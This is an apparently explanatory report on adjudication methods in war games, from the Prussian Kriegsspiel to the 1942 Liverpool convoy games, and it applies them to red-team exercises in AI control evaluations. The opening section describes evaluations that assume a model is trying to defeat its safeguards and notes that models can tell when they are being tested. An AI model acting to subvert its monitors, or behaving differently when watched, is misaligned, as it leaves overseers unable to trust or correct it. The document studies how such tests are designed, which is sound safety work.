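# Fixed rules and free judgement in red-team exercises for AI control: evidence from war games

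## What adjudication is, and why AI control exercises need it

Adjudication means deciding what the players' moves achieve in an exercise. In a war game, two sides give orders to forces that exist only on a map or a screen, so an adjudicator (or umpire) has to decide who wins a battle. The adjudicator can be a person, a panel, a rulebook or a computer program. The control cell, or white cell, is the staff who run the exercise and rule on moves, and who belong to neither side. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) follows the convention of calling the friendly side Blue and the opposing side Red.

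Computer security specialists later adopted the military term "red team" for testers who imitate an attacker, and AI developers borrowed it from them, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Many people now use it for almost any attempt to make an AI model misbehave. AI control is a narrower field, and its exercises look more like the original war games because one team attacks, another defends, and somebody has to decide what the attack achieved.

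### What a control evaluation asks

An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if the system tried to defeat them, not whether it would try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes control from ordinary monitoring because a very capable system might actively work against the controls on it. It also reports that models can now often tell when they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, and an evaluator who only watches the model learns too little. One way around this is to assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards and have somebody play its part.

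The red team plays the AI, either by devising attacks itself or by having a model carry them out, while the blue team chooses and runs the safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a Control Red Team, which in July 2026 published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

Before play starts, the organisers settle how much the red team knows about the safeguards, which tools and systems it may use, how many tries it gets, and what counts as a win. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) argues that a red team's failure is strong evidence only if the red team is better at subverting safeguards than the AI is, so the organisers have a reason to be generous. They may let the red team learn from a failed attack and try again, although a real AI would mostly lack that chance because its overseers would probably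 catch the first failure. They may also give the red team knowledge and resources that the AI lacks, and help from weaker AI systems that people trust. It is unclear how much of this is enough. The same paper offers no reliable way to show that the red team is more capable than the AI, and a sufficiently capable AI may surpass the red team.

It is hard to settle what counts as a win in a control exercise. CSET, reporting on a December 2024 workshop, found it unclear what it means to "break" a model. Part of a control exercise runs on real computers, so some questions, such as whether a program crashed, need no umpire. Others remain open after the run, such as whether a tired employee would have acted on the alarm, whether a flawed piece of work was sabotage or an ordinary mistake, and whether the damage would have been serious. No one will let the harm happen to find out, so somebody has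 to rule on these questions, as in a war game.

The organisers' choices also define a permitted attack set, the attacks that the rules allow and can represent. An attack outside the set cannot score, which can make safeguards look better than they are. Even within the set, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. CSET therefore describes a result as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions."

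### One move, three rulings

War gamers classify adjudication by how much discretion the adjudicator has, using terms that date back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) gives the standard definitions. In rigid adjudication, outcomes follow rules, tables or formulas set in advance, often with dice. In free adjudication, the adjudicator decides outcomes using judgement and experience. In semi-rigid adjudication, the adjudicator starts from the outcome the rules give and can change it. Changing it is called an override. NATO's handbook instead describes a continuum from pure rules to pure discussion, with most real games somewhere in between.

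In an invented example, Red sends ten small boats at night to seize Blue's harbour and needs at least five to land. Under the rulebook, Blue's patrols have a 0.7 chance of stopping each boat.

A rigid adjudicator can use that number in two ways. The first is to take the average, so that 10 × 0.3 = 3 boats land and Blue keeps the harbour every time. The second is to roll dice for each boat. The chance that five or more land is the sum, for k from 5 to 10, of C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), or about 0.15, so Red takes the harbour in roughly three games out of twenty. Both methods are equally rigid and use the same table, but a Blue commander who saw only the averages would never learn of the risk. The ministry's *Wargaming Handbook* similarly warns that umpires who moderate results towards the average can hide what a game could teach about bad luck.

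Suppose that, under semi-rigid adjudication, the dice put three boats ashore. The umpire, knowing that the night is foggy and that the 0.7 was based on clear weather, raises the number of boats to five, and the harbour falls. The change may be a correction or a whim, and a later reader of the record can tell which only if the umpire wrote down the dice result and the reason for the override.

A free adjudicator uses experience instead of a table, so two umpires can both reason honestly and reach different results. One umpire, a former coastguard officer, reasons that the patrols would mistake the boats for the local fishing fleet, and rules that eight of them land. Another, who once served on a patrol that checked every hull, rules that all of them are turned back.

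Suppose Red now hangs fishing lamps on the boats and sails them in among the real fleet, and the rulebook doesn't cover disguise. A rigid adjudicator must treat the boats as undisguised or disallow the move, while a free one can rule on it at once. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, considers this the main strength of free adjudication, because it can handle situations that the designers of the rules did not foresee. However, it takes time and labour, and is exposed to the referees' opinions and biases. Rigid adjudication is fast and can run without a referee. Semi-rigid adjudication has some of the advantages of both, but it is slow because the staff have to think and also feed data into the system.

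A separate choice is who gets to hear the argument. In open adjudication the players listen to the reasoning and may join in. The matrix game is a structured version, which Turnitsa credits to Chris Engle: a player gives reasons why an action should succeed, opponents give reasons why it should not, and the referee sets a probability and rolls. In closed adjudication the umpires confer out of the players' hearing and tell each side only what it would plausibly know. (A "closed game" is something slightly different, a game in which players get only the information they would have in reality, however the umpires reach their rulings.)

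Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022), in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*, recorded practitioners of both kinds at a meeting of the US Naval War College. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the college's war gaming department, described a largely closed practice in which experts in the adjudication cell argue among themselves and will most likely never meet the players. A schedule of two moves a day leaves them only two hours for adjudication, and in one large game players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that runs 10 to 20 war games a year for the US military, argued for open debate between experts, who trade and compromise until they reach an outcome they can all accept.

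Instead of using Sepinsky's method, panel members can vote, or each write down a probability and take the average. A vote at least records how many members dissented, whereas a compromise can leave no record of the disagreement. Sepinsky thinks confidence in a result should grow with the number of experts and their knowledge of the subject. That seems right when the experts' errors are independent, but ten officers who learned the same doctrine at the same school may be little more reliable than one.

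### When a repeat counts as the same

The ministry's *Wargaming Handbook* states that "wargames are not reproducible", because players choose differently each time and chance also affects the outcome. This is true of one of three distinct kinds of reproducibility.

A ruling is reproducible if the same moves get the same outcome. Ruling noise is the share of outcomes that change when the same adjudicator judges the same moves again. The boat raid has no ruling noise when judged by averages. With dice, two judgements of the raid disagree about who holds the harbour about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26). Rigid adjudication can therefore be noisy, but anyone can calculate the noise before the game begins. Measuring a free umpire's noise requires presenting the same moves twice, which is hard to do fairly because people remember their first answers.

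A course of play is reproducible if the same starting position leads to the same run of events. This hardly ever happens with human players, but the ministry does not see it as a drawback, because the new ideas come from unpredictable players.

A finding is reproducible if repeated games support the same conclusion, even if they reach it in different ways. The *Wargaming Handbook* recommends several games with different scenarios, starting conditions or players for this reason. If dice were used to judge a hundred boat raids, each raid would unfold differently, but Red's success rate across the hundred would still usually fall between 8 and 22 per cent.

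The finding could still be wrong. If real patrols stop only half the boats, Red's true chance of taking the harbour is about 62 per cent, but a hundred careful repeats with the 0.7 table will still give figures near 15 per cent.

For the boats, at least, a true interception rate exists and a navy could measure it. An exercise is realistic to the extent that the players' moves and the outcomes that follow match what would happen outside it. It is less clear what realism means for an event nobody has ever seen. Participants at the 2022 forum agreed that adjudicators should aim for plausible outcomes rather than predictive ones. NATO asks for a method that is credible both to the players and to those who use the results, and it sets trust in the results as the goal because no game can be fully accurate to the real world. An umpire can apply these standards by respecting known facts and giving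 reasons that informed critics can attack. But the standards concern what people will believe, and people can share a mistake. Pellegrino raised this problem at the same forum, saying that military experts have practised mostly in peacetime and that their beliefs about a major war are still theory.

### The umpire as the dominant player

This report has so far treated the umpire as neutral but fallible. Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the Naval War College, attacked this view in *Adjudication* (2013), an influential article in the college's quarterly review. He argued that the usual methods fail on novel problems for two reasons. Designers assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when adjudicators are in fact the dominant players. Designers also treat the players' decisions as the game's main product.

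*Adjudication*, an earlier conference paper (Downes-Martin, 2011), gives the reasoning most plainly. It starts with the kind of fighting that war gamers understand, in which shells follow the laws of ballistics, supplies take time to move, and a long history of small-unit actions provides statistics. An adjudicator can work out the range of possible results, then either roll dice to pick one or choose one that puts the players in a situation the sponsor wants to study.

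In a game about an information war in the middle of a regional nuclear conflict, adjudicators have neither physics nor statistics to go on, and few, if any, such wars are on record. They must first decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then what each side hears about it. If they want to steer the game towards the sponsor's question, they must also guess what the players will do next. They know little more than the players do. They may have better expert advisers, but Downes-Martin asks why those experts are not playing. Because the adjudicators decide how the game's world works and who learns about it, they have more power over the result than either team.

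He also draws on psychology: people in the least competent quarter tend to place themselves in the second-highest quarter, and experienced people overrate their control over events that depend on chance. This part of the case is weaker than the rest because it includes no measurement of umpires' actual rulings, and for the point about experience the 2011 paper cites a book on military failures and a *New Yorker* article. The main argument doesn't depend on it, since a humble umpire ruling on a novel problem would hold the same power.

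Downes-Martin proposes two remedies. The first is to record and analyse the adjudicators' beliefs and decisions like those of any other player. The second is to study the players' beliefs and intended messages more than their decisions. The designers of a 2009 nuclear deterrence game at the college tried the second remedy but did not analyse the adjudicators, so the first, which addresses the main complaint, went untested there. In response to the warning, the British ministry's *Wargaming Handbook* asks for adjudication "with as light a touch as possible."

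Downes-Martin doubts that decisions in a game predict what a real adversary would decide, but makes an exception for games that set Blue against Red's capabilities, where Red should simply do the most dangerous thing it can. A control evaluation is a game of that kind, so this worry is weaker in AI control. The worry about adjudicators is more serious. War gamers can often live with a doubtful ruling because they care more about how the players respond to it. Pellegrino told the forum that anyone who focuses on the adjudicated output has an eye "on the wrong ball." But the developer runs a control evaluation for that output, to find out whether the safeguards held, and a doubtful ruling makes the result doubtful too.

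Pellegrino's distinction between explicit and implicit rules of adjudication also serves as a reply to Downes-Martin. According to Burns and colleagues, he counted checklists, combat tables and algorithms as explicit rules, and the rules that experts carry in their heads as implicit ones. An expert who rules freely is therefore still applying rules. These rules come from the expert's own career, they differ dramatically from one expert to the next, and bias affects them most in unfamiliar situations. This leads to what Pellegrino calls "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject-matter expert). Players who get a result that contradicts their own experience conclude that the adjudicators do not know what they are doing, and the adjudicators think the same of the players.

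If Pellegrino is right, rigid adjudication does not get rid of the dominant player. Whoever wrote 0.7 into the boat table decided how the game's world works, perhaps months before the game and perhaps from no better experience than the umpire's. But because the number is written down, a critic can ask where it came from, replace it and run the raid again. An umpire who feels that patrols catch most things is also relying on a rough estimate, which nobody else can look up.

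## The Prussian war game, 1824 to 1876: from dice and tables to the umpire's judgement

The words "rigid" and "free" come from an argument in the Prussian army over how to run the Kriegsspiel (German for "war game"). Georg von Reisswitz, a lieutenant in the guard artillery, published its rules in 1824, improving on a game his father had presented to the king. *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) reports that the chief of the general staff exclaimed that this was not a game but training for war, and that a royal decree then ordered every regiment to play it regularly. In 1876 another Prussian officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed dropping the dice, the tables and nearly all the rules.

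### How Reisswitz's game worked

Officers played on a topographical map at a scale of 1:8,000, so a kilometre of ground took up 12.5 centimetres. Small lead blocks, made to the same scale, stood for half-battalions of infantry, squadrons of cavalry and half-batteries of guns. Each turn covered two minutes of battle. The players wrote orders, as they would to real subordinates, and the umpires moved the blocks to carry them out. Vego puts the minimum at two umpires, one to move the troops and one to work out attacks and record losses.

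The umpires also controlled what each side knew. According to *Kriegsspiel dice* (Heinemann, 2024), they called the teams into the room in turn and showed each one only what it could see from its command post or had learned from its units. Officers on the same team could communicate only by written dispatch, which the umpires held back for as long as a courier would have needed to deliver it.

Players did not have to know the rules, which Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, counts as a key advantage of the game. The permitted attack set therefore included any order that a real commander could give. The umpire used the rulebook only afterwards, to determine how far the troops had marched or who had won the fight. Even in this "rigid" game, the fixed rules mainly governed combat, and the umpire decided anything they did not cover. Schuurman (2017),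 in *Models of war 1770–1830*, finds this discretion already in the father's game of 1812, in which the umpire, typically a senior officer, steered play through situations too complicated for fixed rules.

Reisswitz designed five dice for combat. Die I gave equal forces a 50 per cent chance each, and Dice II to V were for odds of 3:2, 2:1, 3:1 and 4:1. The umpire chose a die from the ratio of numbers, then moved up or down the series to allow for terrain, the types of troops and the situation. A force that outnumbered its enemy three to one started with Die IV, but if circumstances moved it three steps down, it fought with Die I and an even chance. The roll also determined how severe the defeat was, from a simple repulse through a disorderly retreat to a rout, and a beaten unit could neither attack nor defend itself for some time.

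Other figures on the same dice gave the losses from musket and artillery fire, in points. A half-battalion of 450 infantrymen had 90 points, so one point stood for five men. Once it had lost 15 points, or 75 men, the umpire replaced its block with a shorter one, which left a gap in the line that the enemy could march through. Once it had lost 45 points, he took it off the map, on the assumption that troops who had lost half their number would run.

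Reisswitz gave two reasons for using dice. The first was that soldiers fight unevenly, because their nerves vary and they misjudge distances. The second was that if the same situation always produced the same result, players would calculate the best approach and stop holding troops in reserve, which would turn the game into an "unnatural" exercise in calculation. So the inventor of the rigid game already expected players to exploit predictable rules. Dice stopped players from calculating the exact result, but anyone who knew the tables could still work out the odds.

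He took his casualty figures from shooting-range tests that the army reformer Scharnhorst had published in 1813. Soldiers on a range are not under fire, and Heinemann calls the resulting losses "horrendously high". In 1826 a group of officers began reworking the figures, and after some trial games they published a supplement in 1828. The Berlin war game society raised the effect of infantry fire again in 1846. The rules were fixed within each edition, but the deadliness of a volley depended on which edition the regiment owned. Trial games were a weak way to choose better numbers, because officers could learn from them that a number spoiled play but not how many men a volley really hit.

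### The complaints of the 1870s

The game had uneven success at first. The commander of the 24th Infantry Regiment valued his set almost as highly as the regimental flag, until one session ended in a drunken brawl and the regiment gave the game up. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) takes this story from the regiment's own history. It also counts German publications on war games by decade, and finds none in the 1850s, 11 in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s, after Prussia had beaten Denmark, Austria and France.

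Some of the new authors tried to make the rigid game easier to run. Wilhelm von Tschischwitz, an infantry officer, published rules in 1862 that filled 21 pages, compared with 71 for Reisswitz's, and replaced the special dice with an ordinary one and a printed sheet of results. Too Fat Lardies' *Kriegsspiel 1862*, a modern and heavily edited English version, shows how much he still left to the umpire. A side lost one cavalry squadron for 60 points of losses and one company of close-order infantry for 48, but the umpire chose which squadron or company to remove. He could also let a long fight for a village run for a certain time and then settle it with one throw. His decision was final, and the players were not to argue about it during the game.

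Jakob Meckel, a first lieutenant and veteran of the war with France, made the most systematic list of complaints about the game in his *Studien über das Kriegsspiel* (1873). He wrote that calculating losses in detail made the game too slow and added little realism. As umpires, experienced officers should have been passing on their views of tactics, but the rules made them apply a mechanical procedure, which made the job unattractive. Many games therefore had bored or incapable umpires, who made play even more mechanical. Another Prussian officer, Albert von Boguslawski, wrote that "a tedious war game is the grave of interest." The shortage of umpires grew worse as the game became fashionable, because few officers were willing to learn the rules.

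There is less evidence that players exploited the rulebook. Thilo von Trotha, who published his own rules in 1870, stressed that the purpose of the game was to exercise the mind and not to exploit the dice mathematically. He probably wrote this because some players were doing it, but his warning does not record an actual case. The same worry appears in the International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules*, written for people who play the game today, which advise players not to read the rules at all so that they will not try to "game" them.

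Meckel also noted that, in the decades before he wrote, players had begun "emancipating themselves from the rules" and bending them to their liking. Play was therefore probably less rigid than the printed rules, which makes the old game hard to judge.

### Meckel keeps the dice

Meckel objected mainly to how the rules handled an attack. Suppose three red platoons advance across an open field against two blue platoons in a good defensive position, and lose a third of their men on the way. They arrive with the strength of two platoons. The traditional game compared the two sides' numbers at that moment and, because they were equal, gave Red a good chance of winning. Meckel considered this absurd, because real troops lose heart long before a third of them have fallen. A young officer who learned from such a game would take "a world of illusions" into battle.

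The example is slightly unfair to Reisswitz, whose rules did allow for terrain and circumstances. But Meckel was right that a single calculation at the end leaves out what the attackers have been through. He proposed judging the attack in stages. After each round, the umpire would consider the troops' physical condition and morale, set the odds accordingly, and then roll the dice.

He published a table for this purpose in 1875. In one entry, an infantry platoon fires for two and a half minutes at cavalry between 400 and 500 metres away. Before rolling, the umpire has to choose one of five columns, which run from "smallest effect" to "greatest effect". He considers whether the platoon is well placed, whether it has just rushed into position, whether it is under fire itself, and whether the cavalry has surprised it.

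If the men are out of breath and under fire and the umpire chooses the smallest effect, a roll of 1 gives 5 hits and a roll of 6 gives 20. If the men are rested and well placed and he chooses the greatest effect, a 1 gives 60 hits and a 6 gives 120. Assuming the hits rise in even steps from 1 to 6, the average is 12.5 in the first case and 90 in the second.

The luckiest roll in the first column gives a third as many hits as the unluckiest roll in the second. For the same roll, moving from the first column to the second multiplies the hits by between 6 and 12, while the die can multiply them by at most 4 in the first column and 2 in the second. The umpire's choice of column could therefore matter much more than the die, although two sensible umpires would seldom disagree by the full width of the table.

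This was an early form of semi-rigid adjudication, though Meckel's umpire changed the odds and not the result. An umpire who must set the odds before the roll cannot use his discretion to cancel an outcome he dislikes. Schuurman finds similar ideas in other rulebooks of the time, including those of Tschischwitz and Trotha. He thinks Meckel may very well have made the game more realistic but almost certainly failed to make it faster, since working through the tables at every stage takes longer than doing it once.

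### Verdy drops them

Verdy du Vernois had headed the intelligence section of the general staff during the war with France, and later became minister of war. Meckel wrote that he had developed his own game at Verdy's express wish. Meckel thought the tables were too crude to describe a battle, so he made better ones. Verdy was more concerned that beginners could not find their way through the rules, dice and loss tables, and he left them all out of his *Beitrag zum Kriegsspiel* (1876).

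Verdy took his method from the staff ride, an exercise in which officers travelled over real countryside and commanded imaginary troops. The umpire on a staff ride had no tables, so he decided the outcome of each battle as he saw fit, and was supposed to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. Verdy saw that the same principles would work indoors on a general staff map. He kept the separate rooms, written orders and limited information of the older game, but matches were enough to represent the troops.

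The book follows one invented game near Leipzig from start to finish and has no list of rules. In the game, a detachment of two battalions, two squadrons and one battery has to protect its division's left flank. Verdy describes every order and ruling, and often adds what the commander should have done instead. A reader could learn from the book how one good umpire thought, but not how to tell whether another umpire had ruled correctly.

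Accounts differ on whether Verdy gave up dice entirely. According to the International Kriegsspiel Society, his umpire could also set the odds and roll an ordinary die, while Schuurman writes that Verdy stopped using dice altogether. The subtitle of the 1877 French translation, Verdy du Vernois's *Essai de simplification du jeu de guerre*, supports Schuurman's account, as it refers to operations "without the aid of tables or dice".

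Verdy acknowledged that his own war game club had made similar changes nearly twenty years before, and Trotha wrote in a review that players of the older game already used essentially the same method. An anonymous author in Zürich had published a free war game for militia officers as early as 1840. Verdy turned this habit into a recognised method, backed by his authority as a senior staff officer.

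### What the change cost

Anyone who knew the position, the column and the die roll could check a ruling made with Meckel's table. Verdy's umpire had to explain his rulings to the players, and a good explanation may teach more than a casualty figure, but nobody could repeat his reasoning to check that it led to the same ruling.

Meckel and other contemporaries pointed out that the free game needed very good umpires. They thought it might suit the general staff, but that ordinary regiments would be better off with the rigid game. Julius Naumann published new rules for regiments in 1877, a year after Verdy's book, and kept the dice. He argued that players would take an umpire's personal decisions for bias, and that dice would reduce the problem. Many umpires also had little or no experience of combat, so players had little reason to trust their judgement. Naumann's argument is stronger on fairness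 than on accuracy, because dice are impartial even when the tables used with them are wrong.

Rank made it harder still to challenge a ruling. The umpire was usually a senior officer, and Schuurman notes that in later decades a peacetime war game could ruin a career almost as a real war could. A captain therefore had an obvious motive to play as his umpire would have and to avoid manoeuvres the umpire was likely to think foolish. How often this happened is unknown, because the records of the games do not show which manoeuvres players avoided.

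On the other hand, free rulings may have been more consistent than one would expect. The army was adopting what it later called mission tactics, in which a commander tells his subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. This works only if officers think alike, and the general staff used war games to train them to do so. Umpires with this training would probably have given similar rulings on the same moves, though apparently nobody tested this. Such agreement would have made the rulings reproducible without making them more realistic.

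### Which method won

Historians disagree about how widely free play spread after Verdy's game. Schuurman calls the game a huge success and writes that most later German war games were of the free type. Heinemann, an umpire in the International Kriegsspiel Society, says that the story of free play replacing everything else is "frankly wrong", and traces it to a 1908 polemic by Constantin von Altrock.

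Henning collected the 18 Prussian rulebooks then known from 1824 to 1903 and found that 16 used dice. Of the five that appeared after Verdy's book, three used dice (two by Naumann and one by Carl von Zimmermann). Friedrich Immanuel, who wrote the fourth in 1903, thought dice unnecessary but let the umpire decide whether to roll them. The fifth, a 1903 version of Meckel's rules under his name and Fritz von Eynatten's, had no dice.

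This is good evidence that rigid play survived, but it cannot show which method was more common. Verdy's book is not among the 18, and a free game hardly needs a rulebook, so a count of rulebooks will miss most free games. Both sides may well be right, with free play dominant in the general staff, where good umpires were plentiful, and dice still in use in many regiments. That would help explain the compromises, because an army with a few excellent umpires and many ordinary ones needed rules that a strong umpire could depart from and a weak one could rely on.

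### Was free play more realistic?

Meckel's example of the three platoons is a fair argument for judgement, because an officer who had seen an attack falter under fire knew something that the old tables left out. But the example supports Meckel's staged dice rolls as well as Verdy's method, and both men were relying on their own experience of war. Neither appears to have checked whether umpires or tables came closer to the results of real engagements.

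After the wars, German authors published better evidence, statistics on the performance of modern firearms, which Meckel used to improve his tables. The most systematic data of the period therefore went into the rigid game, while the case for the free game was largely about convenience. Farrand Sayre, an American officer who wanted his own army to adopt free play, reported that the Germans had found the rigid game "too great a strain upon the patience". That is a serious objection to a training method, because officers learn nothing from a game they refuse to play, but it is not evidence that an umpire's rulings matched real combat more closely than the tables did.

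Free play also tended to show players too little bad luck, because an umpire who decides each fight on its merits tends to pick the most likely result every time. The Blue commander in the boat raid, whose umpire used only averages, had the same problem. The defenders of dice understood this weakness. Trotha insisted that a shaken or surprised unit must sometimes be able to beat a fresh one, as happens in reality, and that the die made this possible. Meckel called the die the representative of incalculable chance.

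Admirers of the Kriegsspiel often pointed to Prussia's victories. General Prince Kraft zu Hohenlohe-Ingelfingen gave the games much of the credit for how quickly Prussian officers made decisions in the war of 1870–71. But that war ended five years before Verdy's book came out, so if it is evidence for any method, it is evidence for the older game, or for whatever mixture of rules and improvisation the officers actually played.

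The best evidence for free play comes from 1914. Before the war, the German and Russian general staffs each used a free game to explore a campaign in East Prussia, and they drew similar conclusions. Some writers attribute the German victory at Tannenberg partly to the Germans acting on these conclusions while the Russians did not. The outcome gives the shared conclusions some support, but this is only one campaign, and there is no rigid game of the same battle for comparison.

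The western front is a less flattering example. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff from 1891 to 1906, trained his officers with staff rides and war games, and from 1897 he used them to rehearse an invasion of France through Belgium. Vego writes that these games routinely ended with the French army encircled, and that Schlieffen used none of them to consider the political and economic consequences of marching through a neutral country. Vego adds that, by some accounts, Schlieffen did see the consequences but misjudged how Britain would react. In 1914 the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war, and the French army escaped encirclement. Using a casualty table would not have brought Britain into the games either, but an umpire who thought of Britain could have included it, if he had the authority to introduce anything he thought relevant.

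## The Liverpool convoy games of 1942: fixed rules that exposed an unknown attack

In January 1942 the Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit at its Liverpool headquarters to find better tactics for defending Atlantic convoys against U-boats (German submarines) and teach those tactics to escort captains. A convoy was a block of merchant ships sailing in columns, loosely ringed by escort warships. The U-boats attacked at night and on the surface, where the Navy's early sonar, asdic, was little use against them. The unit studied the problem using the kind of tables that Verdy had left out of his game.

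Its director, Gilbert Roberts, was a gunnery specialist who had taught war gaming at the Navy's Tactical School in the 1930s and then left the service with tuberculosis. Most of his staff were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. Jean Laidlaw, aged 21, kept the statistics and plotted each game, and Janet Okell, a teenage rating, was one of the best players.

The story of their discovery comes mainly from memoirs that Roberts wrote in the 1960s, when he was ill and his memory was failing. Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, checked the story against Admiralty files and found many errors.

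### The plotting floor

Paul Strong describes the game in an essay in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017). The staff divided the floor into squares and moved model ships across it. Players commanding escorts stood behind canvas screens and looked out through a slit, so they saw only about as much as a captain would at sea. For each turn, which represented two minutes, they wrote down their course, speed, use of radar and asdic, and intentions. The staff drew the U-boat's track in brown chalk, which the umpires could see but the players could not.

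Roberts adapted the rules from the Navy's own war game rules of the 1920s, according to Carlson. *Royal Navy Wargaming 1929 to 1945 and the Western Approaches Tactical Unit* (Curry and Radigales, 2025) describes such rules as a store of operational analysis from which a captain could learn his chances in a fight. A player could order any course, but the rules limited the result. In one turn, a merchant ship making seven knots covered about 470 yards, and asdic had an effective range of about 1,300 yards. Detailed tables set out what each side's weapons could do. The bookseller Blackwell's dates the unit's rules and combat tables in the book to 1944/45, so the values used in 1942 may have been different.

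### Where the torpedoes came from

Roberts began by asking escort captains what they did when a U-boat torpedoed a ship at night. They talked about going to action stations and increasing speed, but he concluded that "really the answer was nothing." The captains also assumed that U-boats fired from outside the ring of escorts.

To test this, the unit replayed the battle of convoy HG 76, which sailed from Gibraltar in December 1941. According to Parkin (2020), in *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic*, Roberts moved the ships in two-minute steps along the courses in the official reports. He stopped at the loss of the *Annavore*, a merchant ship in the middle of the convoy, because he could not see how a U-boat outside the ring of escorts had hit it.

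The distances explain why. Parkin gives the convoy a width of six miles, so a ship in the middle was about 6,000 yards from either side. Sloan (2019), in *The Royal Navy and organizational learning*, gives the two figures that Roberts relied on. Escorts patrolled up to 5,000 yards out from the convoy, and a German torpedo had a range of 5,400 yards. A U-boat beyond the escorts on one side could therefore just reach the nearest column. To hit the *Annavore*, in the middle, it would have had to fire from about 11,000 yards, about twice the torpedo's range.

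The replay made the captains' account doubtful, but it could not prove that the attacker had been inside the convoy. The convoy had twelve columns but was only three or four ships deep, so a U-boat waiting ahead of it had a much shorter shot, at a target steaming towards the torpedo. A U-boat could also slip through the ring of escorts without going in among the columns.

Roberts looked for the missing evidence by telephoning the headquarters of the Navy's submarines, where the admiral in command, Max Horton, happened to answer. Roberts asked whether, in the previous war, Horton would have crept in among a convoy's ships to fire. "Of course," said Horton. "It is the only way of pressing home an attack." So submariners already knew of the attack, even though the escort captains did not. Sloan points out that the Germans had attacked on the surface at night in the First World War, and that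 Karl Dönitz, who now commanded the U-boats, had recommended doing so in a book. The Navy could have learned much of this without a game, but the replay gave Roberts a reason to ask about it.

Roberts still had to work out how a U-boat got into the convoy. It could drop back from ahead, dive and come up in the middle, push in from the side, or follow from astern. He chose the approach from astern as the safest for the attacker, because lookouts rarely watched the sea behind them. A U-boat was also fast enough to do it. Sloan gives speeds of twelve knots for the U-boat and seven for the convoy, so the U-boat gained about 340 yards a turn and could close a gap of 5,000 yards in half an hour. (Sloan gives the twelve knots as an underwater speed, which no U-boat of 1942 could reach, but a U-boat could easily reach it on the surface.)

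### Raspberry

The team then concluded that a U-boat captain, after firing, would dive and let the convoy pass over him. The escorts' habit of dashing outwards would therefore take them away from him. That night, according to Parkin, Roberts played the U-boat while Laidlaw and Okell commanded the escorts and tested a different response, which Laidlaw named Raspberry. On a single code word, every escort would begin a planned asdic search close around the convoy.

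The next day the unit demonstrated Raspberry to Percy Noble, the admiral in charge of Western Approaches Command. According to Strong, the staff replayed the HG 76 attacks first against the usual tactics and then against Raspberry. Noble had been sceptical, but the demonstration convinced him, and he sent word to Churchill that the fleet would have the new counter-attack within 24 hours.

In Carlson's less dramatic account, Raspberry probably took more than a month to develop, Roberts briefed the Admiralty's adviser on it in early April, and escorts seem to have first used it in May. It was not wholly new. Commander Frederic Walker, the Navy's most successful escort leader, already had a drill called Buttercup, in which his ships turned outwards and fired star shells to light up any U-boat on the surface. Raspberry also used a single order, but it involved the whole ring of escorts, turned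 the ships inwards and put the asdic search first. Roberts himself described the escorts as dropping back and sweeping up behind the convoy like a trawl, but that was a later daytime drill called Artichoke. Sloan and Strong both repeat his mistake.

The tests in Liverpool were weak evidence that Raspberry would work, because the people who had invented it also played the attacker. The unit later tested other tactics more strictly. In its test of Observant, a search pattern from the crew of HMS *Spey*, the U-boat players found a gap that a skilled submariner could use, and the staff changed the pattern. A Canadian officer suggested how the Germans might respond if a second U-boat watched Raspberry from a distance, and the unit developed another drill, Pineapple, from his idea.

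There is some evidence from sea. In October 1942 U-boats torpedoed six ships of convoy SC 104 in just over four hours. The escorts carried out Raspberry, and HMS *Fame* found a U-boat four miles behind the convoy, about where a boat that had dived and waited might be. *Fame*'s depth charges brought it to the surface, but it escaped in rough seas. Sloan also credits the unit's tactics with *Fame*'s sinking of U-353 two days later. However, *Fame* made that contact in the afternoon, about two miles ahead of the convoy, so it is weak evidence about a night search for a U-boat that had fired from inside the convoy.

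### Why fixed rules helped

A war game can have rules about physics, such as how far a ship moves in two minutes, how tightly it turns, how far a lookout can see at night and how far a torpedo runs. It can also have rules about behaviour, which cover what a captain can choose, such as where to fire from and whether to dive afterwards. The unit's tables covered the physics, and the players decided how to behave.

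The belief that U-boats fired from outside the ring was an assumption about how they behaved. If Roberts had made it a rule, players could not have attacked from among the columns, and every game would have seemed to confirm what the captains already thought. A free umpire who shared their belief could have done the same damage by ruling that a lucky torpedo from outside the ring had reached the *Annavore*. With a fixed torpedo range, he could not have done that without openly breaking the rules.

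The records of real losses mattered just as much. The *Annavore* had sunk, and the reports showed where it had been in the convoy. Since neither the loss nor the range could change, Roberts had to question the tactic. A game about a future war can't be checked against such a record, and neither can an evaluation of an AI system that has never tried to defeat its safeguards. Players can still try unexpected attacks, but nobody can tell whether the attacks they leave out are the ones that will happen.

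Rules about physics can also be wrong. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) describes the U-boats' two main torpedoes. The electric one had a short range and left no trail of bubbles, while the steam-powered one left a trail but ran much farther. Roberts's figure of 5,400 yards is fair only for the electric torpedo. A table with both ranges would have weakened his argument, because a U-boat with the steam torpedo might have hit the *Annavore* from much farther away.

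It would also have allowed an attack that worried the Navy's scientists, in which U-boats stayed at a distance and fired long-range salvos at the convoy as a whole. Two wartime studies considered this attack, and Lloyd and his co-authors found in a computer simulation that it would have sunk many more ships. The Germans never adopted it, but no player could have discovered it in a game where every torpedo stopped at 5,400 yards.

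### Was Roberts right about the U-boats?

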